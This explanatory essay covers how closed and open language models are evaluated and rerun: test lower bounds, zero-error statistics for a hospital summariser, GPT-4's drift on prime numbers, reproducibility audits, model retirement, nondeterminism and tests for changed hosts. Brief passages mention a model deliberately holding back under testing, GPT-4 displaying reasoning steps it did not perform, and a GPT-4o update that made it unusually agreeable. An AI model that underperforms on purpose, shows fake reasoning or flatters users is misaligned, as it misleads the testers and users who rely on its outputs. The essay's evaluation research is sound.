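The most widely used systems are usually the right ones for studying how AI affects people, even if they are closed. A school might want to know whether pupils learn more algebra with a particular chatbot. An experiment with a small open model that no pupil uses at home would be easier to reproduce but much less useful to the school. Michaelov and colleagues say that researchers interested in the effects of AI on individuals and society should generally focus on deployed systems, but should justify the choice explicitly. Versioning is still a problem, because if the chatbot changes halfway through the term,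 the experiment will have tested two different systems.

Michaelov and colleagues' other exception is harm. If a health chatbot advises doubling a dose of blood thinner even once, a regulator has reason to ask questions immediately, without knowing what was in the training data. But the advice may have come from a contrived prompt that no patient would type, and anyone comparing two chatbots or deciding whether to ban one still needs to know how often such advice occurs.

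Rogers worried that companies would patch the failures researchers reported, making the next model harder to study. For someone trying to protect patients, however, a patch is a good outcome, as long as it fixes the failure for more than the exact wording in the report.

*Restricting the Model, Missing the System* (2026) argues that outsiders can add to what companies learn from testing their own models, because a provider's test gives only a lower bound on what its model can do. The test measures the capabilities that the provider's own prompts, tools and budget brought out. Someone with better tools or a different idea of the model's strengths may get more out of the same model.

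### Why failure is weaker evidence than success

*What AI evaluations for preventing catastrophic risks can and cannot do* (Barnett and Thiergart, 2024) gives an example of how far such a lower bound can be from the truth. In the CyberSecEval 2 test, GPT-4 Turbo exploited only 5% of a set of buffer overflows, a common kind of flaw in how programs handle memory. A project called Naptime then gave the same model better scaffolding, software around a model that supplies tools and organises its work. With this scaffolding, the model exploited 71% on the first attempt and all of them when it could try several times.

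When a model succeeds at a task, it has at least the ability that task requires. When it fails, it may lack the ability, or the tester may have used a poor prompt, too few attempts or the wrong tools. Barnett and Thiergart point out that testers have no principled way to tell whether they have seen the best a model can do.

Mahran shows that the asymmetry would remain even with perfect prompts if the model might be holding back. A model that can tell two types of X-ray apart can still answer as if they looked the same. A model that cannot tell them apart must answer both in the same way, so it cannot pretend to distinguish them when a tester tries both types. Answers can therefore prove that a model draws a distinction, but they can prove that it is unable to draw one only if the tester assumes that the model is cooperating. The proof treats any randomness as part of the input and assumes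 that nothing carries over from one question to the next. It also covers only the ability to tell inputs apart, which may be necessary for a task but not sufficient.

This is a limit of behavioural tests in general, so it also applies to an open-weight model if the tester looks only at its answers.

Researchers often ignore this asymmetry when they write up failures. Gringras and Salahshoor (2026), in *Frontier Lag*, audited 18,574 papers that evaluated language models and estimated that 52.5% of the abstracts drew conclusions about "AI" as a category instead of the models tested. Many current models have a setting that lets them reason at length before answering, which can change the results a lot. Only 21.2% of the full papers on such models disclosed whether it was on. Gringras and Salahshoor give a made-up but typical example. A team tests GPT-4o mini, a small and cheap model, without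 tools or extended reasoning. The abstract reports that language models fail at clinical diagnosis, and a newspaper shortens this to "AI fails at clinical diagnosis". Gringras and Salahshoor did not rerun any of the studies they audited, so nobody knows how many of the reported failures would disappear with a stronger model or better settings.

For a practical tester, the asymmetry partly reverses. The hospital is testing one product, set up the way its doctors will use it. Nobody doubted that the product could write a correct summary, so the hospital learns almost nothing from seeing one, but a summary that omits a dose shows that the product sometimes leaves doses out. The vendor may reply that a better prompt would have prevented the omission, but that helps only if the hospital will use it.

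Someone who worries about misuse cannot limit the test to one setup in this way, because attackers will look for the setup that works best. Barnett and Thiergart therefore say that failing to find a dangerous ability is reassuring only if testers are better than attackers at drawing it out.

### Three hundred notes without a serious error

Suppose that in March the hospital randomly picks 300 notes of the kind it wants the product to summarise. It runs each note once, and a pharmacist compares every summary with the original. None has a missing or wrong dose, which the hospital has defined as a serious error. The hospital still needs to work out how high the error rate could be.

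If the true rate is p, one note comes through without a serious error with probability 1 − p. If the notes are independent, all 300 do so with probability (1 − p)^300. The usual 95% upper bound is the value of p at which this probability falls to 5%:

(1 − p)^300 = 0.05, so p = 1 − 0.05^(1/300) ≈ 0.0099, or about 1%.

If the product made serious errors in more than about 1% of such notes, a test like this would have had less than a 5% chance of finding none.

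Medical researchers use a shortcut called the rule of three, which sets the upper bound at 3 divided by the number of cases, here 3/300 or 1%. *Systematic reviews of adverse effects* recommends it for trials in which no patient had a particular side effect, and warns against concluding from "zero events" that a treatment does not cause the effect. The full formula lets users choose how cautious to be, as *Statistical design considerations for pilot studies transitioning therapies* explains. At 99% confidence, 300 clean notes give a bound of about 1.5%.

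A 1% bound could still mean up to 200 serious errors a year if the hospital summarises 20,000 notes. A product that makes a serious error in one note out of 200 would pass this test about 22% of the time. To lower the bound to 0.1%, the hospital would need to check about 3,000 notes and find no serious errors.

The calculation also depends on the notes being independent and representative. If the hospital took ten notes from each of 30 patients, and the product tends to misread the same drug name every time, the hospital has much less evidence than 300 separate cases would provide. If all the notes came from the heart clinic, the bound doesn't cover the children's ward. *Exploring the scientific underpinnings of investigating safety signals* mentions that drug-safety specialists also apply the rule of three to subgroups such as age groups. If only 30 of the hospital's 300 notes were about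 children, the full formula gives a bound of about 9.5% for children. This weakness is more severe in published benchmarks because, as Barnett and Thiergart point out, real tasks are not drawn from standardised test sets.

And the pharmacist has to be good at spotting missing doses, or the clean result may only mean that nobody noticed them.

None of these conditions depends on whether the model is closed, so an open-weight model with the same results on those 300 notes would get the same bound.

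Suppose the pharmacist had found one serious error. The observed rate would be 1 in 300, or 0.33%, and the 95% upper bound would rise to about 1.6%. If the hospital required a product that never omits a dose, this error would rule the product out, though no number of error-free notes could prove that it met the standard. If the hospital knew that its own staff made such errors in 3% of summaries, the product would still look better, and the error should hardly affect the decision.

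### The decision is about next month

In June the vendor updates the product. The 1% bound is still correct for the March version, but the 300 notes alone don't bound the June version's error rate. If the hospital knew that the update had raised the error rate by at most half a percentage point, it could use a bound of 1.5%. But the March notes contain no evidence about the size of the change, so the hospital would need some other evidence, such as the vendor's own tests. If the March notes had contained an error, the vendor might have fixed its cause by June, but the hospital would still know from that error to check for missing doses.

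The critics' best reply to the whole argument is that the hospital, like the scientist, is making a prediction, because it ran its test to decide what its doctors should use from now on. Michaelov and colleagues write that a closed model's performance on a task "cannot predict future performance". If so, separating the two kinds of inference doesn't solve the hospital's problem, because it has to decide about the rest of the year and has a reliable finding only about March. The rule of three is useful for a drug partly because the tablets sold after the trial contain the same compound as the tablets in it, whereas a closed model may change after the test.

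The critics are right that the hospital needs the system to stay the same and that the test cannot show that it will. But "cannot predict" is too strong, because a March result is a reasonable guide to April if the vendor has promised not to change the product and the hospital has some way to detect changes. The hospital can also keep checking a sample of live summaries and repeat the full test after each announced update. If the pharmacist needs ten minutes per note, a full test of 300 notes takes 50 hours, which a large hospital could manage a few times a year but not every week.

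If the hospital ran an open-weight model on its own computers, it would decide when to update. It would still need to retest occasionally, because patients and doctors' writing habits change, but it wouldn't have to wonder whether someone else had changed the model.

This matters less if the hospital can easily stop using the product, because a test that is good for a few months may then be all it needs. If the hospital is about to sign a five-year contract, the March test covers only the first version of a product the vendor will probably change many times, so the hospital should care at least as much about the contract's terms on updates.

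## What happens when tests of commercial models are run again

How much buyers and scientists should worry about updates depends on how much commercial models change in practice. Some researchers have sent the same questions to the same models months apart. Others have tried to rerun published studies with the original materials, which reveals different problems.

### GPT-4 and the prime numbers

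In the best-known repeated test, reported in *How Is ChatGPT's Behavior Changing over Time?*, Chen, Zaharia and Zou (2023) gave the same questions to the March and June 2023 versions of OpenAI's GPT-3.5 and GPT-4. They used a setting that kept the randomness of the answers low. One task was to say whether a number is prime.

The first version of their paper tested GPT-4 on 500 numbers, and the model seemed to have become much worse at labelling them. According to Scientific American's *Yes, AI Models Can Get Worse over Time*, it labelled 97.6% correctly in March and 2.4% in June. Many users took the paper as confirmation of their suspicion that OpenAI had made GPT-4 worse to save on computing, which the company denied.

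Narayanan and Kapoor replied in *Is GPT-4 getting worse over time?* that all 500 numbers were prime, so the correct answer was always yes. They ran the same test on 500 numbers that were not prime. The March version of GPT-4 almost always guessed that a number was prime, and the June version almost always guessed that it was not.

Suppose, as an extreme case, that a program answers "prime" to every number and its successor answers "composite" to every number. Neither can recognise a prime, but from the first program to the second, the score falls from 100% to 0% on a test of 500 primes and rises from 0% to 100% on a test of 500 composites. On an equal mix, both score 50%.

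Chen and colleagues later added 500 composites to the test. On all 1,000 numbers, GPT-4's accuracy fell from 84.0% in March to 51.1% in June. The June version labeled 98.7% of the numbers composite (the paper prints 99.7%, but its other figures imply 98.7%). It got 499 of the 500 composites right but only 12 of the 500 primes, the same 2.4% accuracy on primes that had caused the alarm.

The March score is harder to explain as a fixed habit. If the March version again got 97.6% of the primes right, or 488, it must have got about 352 of the composites right to reach 840. That is about 70%, whereas a program that always says "prime" would get none of them right. But Chen and colleagues drew their composites at random from all those between 1,000 and 20,000, and about two thirds of those end in an even digit or a 5, so the last digit is enough to show that they aren't prime. Narayanan and Kapoor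 had removed every composite with a factor below 30 to prevent this shortcut. Both results would make sense if the March version could recognize the easy composites and guessed that every other number was prime.

The June version had also stopped showing its work. The prompt told the model to think step by step, a method called chain-of-thought prompting, but the average answer fell from 638 characters in March to about four in June, roughly the length of "[No]". The instruction raised the March version's accuracy from 59.6% to 84.0% but made almost no difference in June because the model did not follow it.

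The two teams disagreed about how much the March version's steps were worth. For 19,997, the model listed all the primes that might divide it and then stated that none did, without doing any divisions. Narayanan and Kapoor called this pretending, though they admitted that the line between pretending and calculating is unclear. Chen and colleagues inspected eight answers and thought the logic was mostly sound, with some arithmetic errors. Seven of the eight reached the right conclusion. In another answer, the model wrote that 3 does not divide 4,323, although 3 × 1,441 = 4,323.

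### A changed habit or a lost ability

Narayanan and Kapoor distinguished a model's capability, which is what it can do, from its behaviour, which is what it does in response to a particular prompt. A model acquires its capabilities mainly in its first long training run, which is too expensive to repeat. Companies then fine-tune it regularly and much more cheaply, which can bring out or suppress capabilities. So one would expect capabilities to stay much the same between March and June while behaviour changed a lot, and Narayanan and Kapoor found nothing in the paper that contradicted this.

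They were right that the prime test did not show a lost ability, but it also left open whether the ability was still there. To show that it was, somebody would have needed to find a prompt that made the June version work through the steps again and score as well as the March version.

In another test in the revised paper, Chen and colleagues asked GPT-4 to count the happy numbers in short ranges, which requires a number rather than a yes-or-no answer. A number is "happy" if repeatedly replacing it with the sum of its squared digits eventually gives 1. For example, 13 gives 1 + 9 = 10, and 10 gives 1 + 0 = 1. GPT-4's accuracy fell from 83.6% to 35.2%, so the drop was not limited to lists of primes. But the June version again skipped the steps, and it tended to answer 0 or 1, so the most likely cause is the same change in behavior.

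For users, a change in a model's behavior can be as bad as a loss of ability. In the programming test, the June version of GPT-4 put extra text around its code, so fewer of its answers ran without editing. Narayanan and Kapoor objected that nobody had checked whether the code was correct. This is a good objection if the question is how well GPT-4 can program, but a company whose software ran GPT-4's answers automatically would have had a broken product in June. Narayanan and Kapoor accepted this, and said that such changes make it hard to do reproducible research or build reliable products on a company's API.

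A paper written in April could have reported that GPT-4 can recognise primes, and one written in July could have reported that it cannot. Both papers could have been wrong about the model's abilities, even though they would have described its outputs accurately.

The size of these changes is not typical. Chen and colleagues said they wanted to show that large drift can happen on simple tasks, not to assess the models as a whole. They cite an earlier monitoring project, ChatLog, which found that most shifts on common benchmarks were below 5%. Some of their results also improved. GPT-3.5 rose from 49.6% to 76.2% on the prime test, and GPT-4 got better at questions that require combining several facts.

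They also compared two dated versions that OpenAI was offering at the same time. Their results show how much a product can change when the company moves its users to a new version, but not whether the March version itself stayed the same.

### Longer series and fixed versions

Venugopal, Mahjoubi and Olivetti (2026), in *Probing Materials Knowledge in LLMs*, followed OpenAI's models for longer. Over the 18 months to December 2025, they repeatedly used the same prompts to ask the models to predict the bandgaps of the same materials from their chemical formulas. A bandgap, measured in electronvolts (eV), is the energy an electron needs before it can carry a current through a material.

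The maximum variation reported for each model is the largest difference between its prediction error on any one date and its average error over all the dates.

| Model | Average error (eV) | Maximum variation |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 1.3 | 9% |
| A GPT model fine-tuned for the task | 0.84 | 13% |
| GPT-3.5 | 2.4 | 19% |
| GPT-4o | 1.9 | 43% |

For GPT-4, 9% is about 0.1 eV, so the error on its most unusual date was roughly 1.2 or 1.4 eV. A difference that small would rarely change a paper's conclusion, but GPT-4o's 43% difference, about 0.8 eV, would change it.

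Venugopal and colleagues attribute the 43% to a change on 20 November 2024 in the endpoint, the address to which their software sent requests. They call the update undocumented, but the source they cite is OpenAI's own page on GPT-4o versions, which lists a new snapshot with that date. So the largest number in the series probably reflects a switch from one version of GPT-4o to another. A researcher who had requested an older snapshot by its full name could have avoided the switch for as long as OpenAI kept that snapshot available.

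The smaller numbers are hard to interpret because repeated runs differ by chance, and a measure based on the most unusual date will always show some variation. Venugopal and colleagues say that the fine-tuned model's 13% could come from changes at OpenAI or from randomness, and they do not separate the two.

Checking whether a snapshot stays fixed requires running the same tests on it again. Pereira (2026), in *Does ISO-Grounded NFR Specification Improve LLM Code Generation?*, did this as a side check in a study of programming prompts. With one of the prompts, a snapshot of GPT-5.4 solved 93% of 164 programming tasks in April and May 2026 and 92% in August. It did better on one task and worse on three, so 97.6% of the individual results were the same. A difference this small could easily be chance.

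An earlier check in June had looked less reassuring, but it is weak evidence that the model changed. The share solved rose from 63% to 77% on 30 of the tasks, many of which Pereira had chosen because the model had failed them the first time. If some of those failures were bad luck, even an identical model would be expected to do better on a rerun.

Three months of stability on one set of short programs does not guarantee stability on other tasks or with other providers. Huang (2026), in *Decomposing Yes-No Bias in LLM Moral Judgment*, treats both the model's version and the date the company served it as part of what a study measures. Still, the largest changes that Chen and Venugopal and their colleagues found came with a change of version, which a researcher can partly control by naming a snapshot.

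### Rerunning other people's studies

All these teams were rerunning their own tests. Rerunning somebody else's is usually harder, as Angermeir and colleagues found when they tried to reproduce studies from two leading software engineering conferences in 2024. They started with 85 papers reporting experiments with language models. Seven came from the second conference, and the team chose those seven because they had ACM badges for their materials, which the team hoped would make the studies easier to rerun.

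OpenAI's models appeared in 69 of the 85 papers. Only 18 of those 69 came with code and data that looked complete, and only five of the 18 could be run. The team ran each of the five up to 30 times, or until it had spent $500. It counted a published number as reproducible if it fell within the middle 95% of the team's own results. No study had all its numbers reproduced. Two had most of them reproduced, and the team judged the other three not reproducible.

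The table gives one example from each study. The scores are on different scales, so only the comparison within a row means anything.

| Task | Published score | Middle 95% of reruns | Result for the whole study |
|---|---|---|---|
| Translating Python programs into other languages | 79.9% | 45.6–55.3% | Not reproduced |
| Summarising Python code | 16.38 | 14.51–15.49 | Not reproduced |
| Writing search patterns for text | 11.8 | 7.5–9.2 | Mostly not reproduced (5 of 26 numbers fit) |
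| Finding security flaws | 75.2% | 53.1–81.5% | Partly reproduced (about two thirds fit) |
| Sorting entries in system logs | 0.881 | 0.896–0.902 | Partly reproduced (25 of 32 numbers fit) |

The code-translation study had the largest gap, at 24 points. Even the best of the 15 reruns translated only 56% of the Python programs correctly, so randomness is a poor explanation for the difference, but the actual cause is unclear. The original paper named the model only as GPT-4, so Angermeir and colleagues had to pick a version and chose the June 2023 snapshot. They also had to rebuild the software that runs the translated programs in five languages. Either substitution could explain the gap, as could a mistake in the original study.

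The summarising study matters more for Rogers's argument about comparing methods, because rerunning it changed the conclusion as well as the numbers. The study had reported that adding certain information to the prompt improved the summaries. In the reruns, the added information still helped slightly with Java, but it made the summaries for Python and PHP worse than those from the ordinary prompt. This paper also hadn't named the exact version of GPT-3.5 it used. Angermeir and colleagues may have used a newer one, and they suspect that it needs different prompts. If so, the method may have had an advantage only with the version originally tested.

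The pass mark is stricter when scores vary less between reruns. The log-sorting program gave almost the same score every time, so the published 0.881 counted as a failure against reruns of about 0.90, although the two are practically equal. In the security study, one measure ranged from 50% to 82% across the 30 reruns, so almost any plausible published number would have passed. The main problem there is that the original experiment was run only twice, which is too few when results vary that much.

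### Careless reporting and closed models

Most of the studies failed because of poor reporting, which using an open model would not have prevented. Of the 85 papers, 35 came with no code or data, and another 15 had materials too incomplete to repair. Eight identified the model only as something like "ChatGPT" or "LLM". Only 29 gave the temperature, the setting that controls how random the answers are.

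Among the 18 papers that looked ready to run, Angermeir and colleagues recorded missing files in six, problems with the versions of supporting software in six, and other faults in the code in five. Retired models affected five papers according to their list of obstacles, though they write "at least four" in the text. They partly reran two of those five studies with the remaining models. They found another obstacle in each of the other three, so a retired model was not the only recorded obstacle in any of the 13 failed attempts.

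Retired models are a more serious obstacle than broken scripts or missing files. A determined researcher can often fix a script or ask the authors for a file (Angermeir and colleagues chose not to contact them, to keep the work independent), but nobody outside OpenAI can bring back Codex. Angermeir and colleagues also considered retired models the only obstacle on the list specific to commercial models.

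The missing version details partly support each side's case. The version of GPT-4 should have been stated, which would have taken one line. But if the same detail had been missing for an open-weight model, another team could have downloaded every version from that period and tried them all. With GPT-4, the team could try only the versions OpenAI still offered, which made a small omission permanent.

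A much larger survey supports the same conclusion, although its categories are less clear-cut. Siddiq, Islam-Gomes and colleagues (2025), in *Large Language Models for Software Engineering*, examined 640 papers published between 2020 and 2025. They checked each paper and its materials for signs of trouble but did not rerun the experiments. Only 13.3% of the papers showed no such signs.

Of the papers examined, 35.5% had missing or incomplete code and 32.2% lacked version information. The most common category, at 35.9%, was access or legal problems, which includes papers whose authors forgot to attach a licence to their own code as well as problems caused by closed models. The version category also covers ordinary software libraries and datasets. Another 199 papers didn't give the exact prompts, which their authors could have published whatever model they used.

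Of the 230 papers with access problems, 100 (43%) also had version problems, compared with about 26% of the other 410 papers. Commercial APIs could explain this difference if they caused some of both problems, but so could careless authors, because someone who forgets the licence may well forget the version number too.

Code problems fell from 44.1% of papers in 2023 to 31.4% in 2025. Version problems rose from 12.5% in 2022 to 40.8% in 2025, and access problems affected nearly half the papers in 2024 before falling to 40.2%. Siddiq and colleagues attribute the rise to commercial APIs. This is plausible, but the papers from 2024 and 2025 came mainly from three leading conferences, while the earlier ones came from a much wider mix. The survey also compared years rather than open and closed models, so it cannot show how many of the problems would disappear if everyone switched to open models.

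The reruns by Angermeir and colleagues can't show whether studies of closed models are harder to reproduce than studies of open ones, since they left out every paper that did not use OpenAI. A fair test would take studies with complete code and exact version names, some on closed models and some on open ones, and rerun them all after a few years. Pereira's check comes close to doing this for closed models, but it covers only three months. The studies on open models would need to be just as well documented, because having a downloaded model doesn't help if the script that uses it is missing.

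Badges don't solve the problem. A year after the conferences, about half of the papers with ACM's badge for reusable materials no longer met its requirements, according to Angermeir and colleagues. Siddiq and colleagues found version problems in half of the 34 papers from 2025 that had a badge of any kind. Reviewers normally check that the materials work when they award a badge, but neither they nor the authors can promise that a company will keep offering the model.

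### How long the models last

However well a study is reported, no one can rerun it on the same closed model once the provider has retired that model. Wolfrath and colleagues estimated how soon this happens in biomedicine. They searched the abstracts of papers from 2022 onwards for named language models and looked up when each provider had retired the model or planned to.

Of the 8,931 mentions of models, 3,715 (41.6%) were of a model whose retirement date fell before the paper came out or within two years after. The total includes open-weight models, which have no retirement date. Among commercial models reached through an API, the share is about 54%.

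Only 256 mentions, or 2.9%, were of a model that the provider had retired before the paper was published. The share was much higher for some models. Of 172 papers that used Claude 3.5 Sonnet, which Anthropic released in June 2024 and retired in October 2025, 57 appeared after the retirement. Readers could not have rerun those papers' tests of the model even on the day of publication.

The abstract gives a median of 538 days between publication and retirement, and the results section gives a mean of 546, both about 18 months. These figures cover only models with a known retirement date. GPT-4o had none when Wolfrath and colleagues made their count, so its roughly 1,300 papers are not part of the 41.6%, although some of them will be if OpenAI retires it soon.

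The count has other gaps. Wolfrath and colleagues used a language model to read the abstracts, and two people who checked 50 of its extractions found it about 96% accurate. They left out papers that said only "ChatGPT" or "Claude", which are probably the hardest to repeat. They also assumed that a model stays the same until its provider retires it, so any unannounced changes would make the problem worse than the count shows. They did not try to rerun any of the studies, so the 41.6% measures how often the model will be gone within two years, not how often a rerun would have given a different result while the model was still available.

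Two years is also an arbitrary limit. It may be long enough for a paper about which chatbot best answers patients' questions this year, since few people will want to repeat that test in 2030. But it is short for a paper used to support a medical guideline, because the committee that wrote the guideline may want to revisit the evidence long afterwards.

The reruns may also have become impossible to repeat. When Wolfrath and colleagues compiled their list, OpenAI had scheduled both GPT-4 and GPT-3.5-turbo for retirement on 23 October 2026. Angermeir and colleagues used one or the other in at least four of their five reruns. If OpenAI kept to that date, someone who doubts that GPT-4 translates only about half of the Python programs correctly can no longer check by repeating the test on OpenAI's service.

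### What saved outputs can rescue

When a model is no longer available, other researchers can still check some of a study if the original team kept the model's answers. *How Reproducible Are Evaluation Conclusions?* (Sarkar, 2026) shows how much can be checked this way. Sarkar gave eight language models the same set of written instructions several times and asked them to list its rules, conditions and other parts. He then ranked the models by how consistently they listed the same parts.

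Sarkar took the main measurements between 30 May and 11 June 2026. By 17 August, the company that hosted the models had withdrawn four of the eight models measured, and ten of all 15 that the paper mentions, so nobody could repeat the study as designed. But Sarkar had saved 293 complete answers from the models and could use them to check the analysis for mistakes.

One part of the study measured how many runs it takes for a model's average to settle. According to the instructions for Sarkar's program, an average had settled once it stayed within 5% of its final value, but the program required it to stay within 0.05 of one listed item, which is much stricter. Of the 98 combinations of model and prompt, 50 settled before the last run under the stricter rule and 80 under the looser one. Anyone with the saved answers can recalculate both figures, but readers with only a table of final scores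 could not have noticed the discrepancy.

The ranking was also weaker than it looked. Sarkar randomly resampled the same prompts thousands of times and ranked the models again each time. The least consistent model stayed last in 99% of the samples, but the top two kept their places in only 68%, so the data could show which model was worst but not which was best. This was because the study had used too few prompts, not because models had been withdrawn. One of the top two had been scored on only three prompts.

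Saved answers cannot answer a question that needs a new run. An earlier version of the study claimed that models from the Chinese company DeepSeek were inaccessible, because every attempt to use one had failed. Sarkar later suspected that the attempts had failed because the program stopped waiting for an answer after 60 seconds. By then the host had withdrawn the model, so Sarkar could not test this and had to drop the claim without knowing what had gone wrong.

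In this study, Sarkar tested open models through a commercial service instead of running them locally. This brings back some of the problems of closed models. The host can withdraw a model at short notice, and Sarkar could not prove that the host had been running the weights it advertised. But a laboratory with the right hardware could still download one of the withdrawn models and rerun Sarkar's prompts on it, though its copy might differ slightly from the hosted one. Outsiders cannot do this with a retired version of GPT-4 and will have only the answers that somebody saved.

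## Why answers vary, how a changed model is detected, and what to report

Even while a commercial model is still available, it can answer the same prompt differently on the same afternoon. Someone who reruns a study and gets a different score has to work out whether the provider changed the model or the score would have changed anyway. To do that, they need to know where the variation comes from.

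### Sampling and temperature

The software that picks each word works from a score that the model gives to every possible next word, and the temperature setting controls how strongly the highest scores dominate. If word i has the score z_i and the temperature is T, the software picks that word with probability

P(i) = e^(z_i / T) / Σ_j e^(z_j / T)

where the sum runs over all possible words. Suppose there are only two, with scores of 2 and 1. At a temperature of 1, the software picks the first word 73% of the time. At 0.5 this rises to 88%, and at zero the software always takes the higher-scoring word.

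Researchers can handle this kind of randomness by running each prompt many times and reporting how much the results vary. Many set the temperature to zero instead, but Feuerriegel and colleagues point out that some leading models, such as GPT-5, no longer let users set it. Even at a temperature of zero, commercial APIs can give different answers to the same prompt.

### Rounding and batches

*Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference*, a September 2025 article from the AI company Thinking Machines Lab, explains why answers vary. Computers store a limited number of digits, so the order in which numbers are added can change the result. With three significant digits, 1,000 + 4 rounds to 1,000, and adding another 4 gives 1,000 again. If the two 4s are added first, the sum is 1,000 + 8, which rounds to 1,010. A language model does an enormous number of such additions for every word.

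The main cause of the variation is batching. A server processes many users' requests together, and the fastest way to divide up the sums depends on how many requests are in the batch. The order of the additions behind one user's answer therefore depends on how busy the server is, which the user can neither see nor control. People often attribute the variation to the unpredictable order in which a graphics chip's many processors finish, but the article shows that this is mostly wrong, since a chip that multiplies the same two matrices 1,000 times gets exactly the same result every time.

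To measure the effect, the company's researchers sent the prompt "Tell me about Richard Feynman" 1,000 times to a large open-weight Qwen model at temperature zero. They got 80 different texts, each 1,000 tokens long (a token is a word or piece of a word). All 1,000 answers began with the same 102 tokens. Then 992 said Feynman was born in "Queens, New York", and eight said "New York City". The most common text appeared only 78 times.

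Both birthplaces are correct, so this difference wouldn't change a score. But each word becomes part of the input for the next one, so a near-tie early in a long calculation can change the final answer.

The researchers then replaced three kinds of operation with versions that add numbers in the same order whatever the batch size, and all 1,000 answers were identical. In a separate speed test with a smaller model, the change increased the time to generate 1,000 short answers from 26 seconds to 42. LMSYS's *Towards Deterministic Inference in SGLang and Reproducible RL Training* (2025) describes how developers built the same approach into SGLang, a program for running open-weight models.

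A laboratory with its own copy of a model can therefore remove this source of variation if it accepts slower runs. Customers of a closed model depend on the provider to do it, and Michaelov and colleagues report that even the APIs that let users adjust sampling don't offer fully repeatable output. The fix works only for one combination of hardware and software, so a second laboratory with different chips may still get slightly different numbers.

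### Precision, hosts and routing

Companies that host models can save money by storing the weights less precisely, which is called quantization. A model with 27 billion weights takes up about 54 gigabytes at 16 bits per weight and about 13.5 at 4 bits. But 4 bits can represent only 16 values, so most of the weights shift slightly. Averaging repeated runs reduces the random variation from sampling, but it doesn't remove the effect of this shift, which is the same in every run.

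Zhu, Ye and colleagues (2025), in *Auditing Black-Box LLM APIs with a Rank-Based Uniformity Test*, point out that hosts have a financial reason to do this without telling anyone. Other differences between hosts are visible to anyone who checks. *API-TAIL* (2026), a paper from the company TokenRhythm Technologies, covers 36 hosted copies of two open-weight models that the company had fully probed. Ten used roughly 4-bit weights, had a documented system prompt added by the host, or ignored the temperature the user requested.

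These differences can affect scores. *Open weight LLMs exhibit inconsistent performance across providers* (Willison, 2025) describes how the testing firm Artificial Analysis compared several hosts of gpt-oss-120b, an open-weight model from OpenAI. The hosts' scores on a mathematics competition differed widely, even though the firm averaged 32 runs for each.

Many researchers use open-weight models through a routing service, which offers models from many hosts through one API and chooses a host for each request. In *Request routing services undermine the reproducibility of open weight LLMs*, Higton, Tucker and Barrie (2026) tested how routing affects a common task in political science. They had eight open-weight models classify sentences from British party manifestos by ideology, 100 times per sentence, through OpenRouter and 33 hosts. They also ran five model configurations on their own hardware,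 collecting about a million classifications in total across all runs.

Through OpenRouter, the share of sentences that got the same label all 100 times ranged from 26% to 92% across models. On the researchers' own hardware at temperature zero, every sentence got the same label each time. For five of the eight models, most of the variation arose within hosts rather than between them, so choosing a single host would not have solved the problem.

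This measure is strict because it counts a sentence as inconsistent even if it gets the same label 99 times out of 100. If every classification had an independent 1% chance of differing from the usual label, only about 37% of sentences would get the same label 100 times in a row. The 26% is therefore compatible with labels that nearly always agree. A researcher who averages thousands of sentences to place a party on a left-right scale may hardly notice the variation, but a researcher who quotes the label of a particular sentence could be reporting one that the model rarely gives it.

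The study weakens the advice to use an open-weight model, set the temperature to zero and consider the work reproducible. Open weights make a study repeatable if the researchers, or someone after them, run the model on hardware they control. A study run through a routing service has most of the same problems as one run on a closed model, even if its methods section names an open-weight model. Another team can still download the weights later and run the test properly.

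### Hidden instructions and new weights

A provider can also change the system prompt, the text it places before the user's prompt. *Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs* (Chauvin, Le Merrer and colleagues, 2025) lists three incidents in 2025 in which the version of Grok on the social network X ran with an altered system prompt under the same product name. Grok's developer, xAI, blamed rogue employees for two of them and a bad update for the third.

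When people say that a model has changed, they usually mean that it has new weights. In April 2025, OpenAI released a training update that made GPT-4o unusually agreeable, then withdrew it within four days. Ristea and Mavroudis (2026), in *Referential Security as a New Paradigm for AI Evaluations*, note that the model was called GPT-4o throughout. A researcher who had tested its personality the week before could not know whether the results still applied.

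### Comparing answers from two dates

Outsiders can look for a change by asking the same questions on two dates and checking whether the answers differ by more than chance. Chauvin and colleagues describe a version for questions with right and wrong answers. If there are P questions, and the model gets question p right with frequency a_p on the first date and b_p on the second, the average difference is

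S = (1/P) Σ_p |a_p − b_p|.

Suppose a model answers one question correctly five times out of five in March and once out of five in June, so S = |1.0 − 0.2| = 0.8. If nothing had changed, it would not matter which answers came from which month. The tester therefore pools the ten answers and divides them into two groups of five in every possible way. Of the 252 ways, 12 give a difference of at least 0.8. The p-value is 12/252, or about 4.8%, just below the usual 5% threshold for rejecting "no change". With more questions there are too many divisions to list, so a computer tries a few thousand at random.

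Because S adds up the size of each difference, changes in opposite directions don't cancel out. If a model switches from always answering "prime" to always answering "composite", its score on an equal mix of primes and composites stays at 50%, but S takes its highest possible value, 1.

The test needs only text, so it works on any closed model, including a finished product with all its filters. Chauvin and colleagues used 100 algebra questions, with ten answers per question on each side of the comparison. At the prices they assumed, one comparison would cost about 75 cents. Continuous monitoring costs more. DailyBench, a project that tested five models four times a day, closed after 40 days because it cost $5 a day.

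The test can only find changes that affect the chosen questions. A hospital that tests with algebra questions would not notice if its product started leaving out drug doses, so it should test with its own notes. A provider could also recognise questions from a public benchmark and treat them differently. Frequent testing also produces false alarms. At the 5% significance level, an hourly test would produce more than 400 a year on a model that never changed.

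### Comparing a host with a local copy

Someone who has the weights can also test whether a host is really running the model it advertises. Zhu and colleagues designed their rank-based uniformity test for this. For each prompt, the tester gets one answer from the host and generates many, for example 100, with a local copy. The tester then scores every answer by how far down its words tend to fall in the local copy's list of likely next words.

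Next, the tester finds the percentile of the host's answer among the local ones. If 30 of the 100 local answers score lower, the percentile is 0.30. (The test breaks ties at random.) If the host runs the same model with the same settings, its answer is simply another draw from the same pool, so the percentile is equally likely to fall anywhere between 0 and 1. Answers from a different model tend to bunch together. To measure the bunching over n prompts, the tester sorts the percentiles from lowest to highest, calls them r_1 to r_n, and calculates

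ω² = 1/(12n) + Σ_i ((2i − 1)/(2n) − r_i)².

With four prompts, perfectly even percentiles would be 0.125, 0.375, 0.625 and 0.875. If the tester finds 0.10, 0.40, 0.60 and 0.90, ω² is about 0.02, but if the percentiles are 0.70, 0.80, 0.90 and 0.95, it is about 0.61, which is above the rough cut-off of 0.46 for the 5% level.

The test needs only one API call per prompt and works with ordinary questions, so a dishonest host would find it hard to spot. Most of the computation goes into running the local copy. In experiments by Zhu and colleagues, the test was better than two competing tests at detecting when a model had been quantized, fine-tuned further, given hidden instructions that weakened its safeguards, or replaced entirely.

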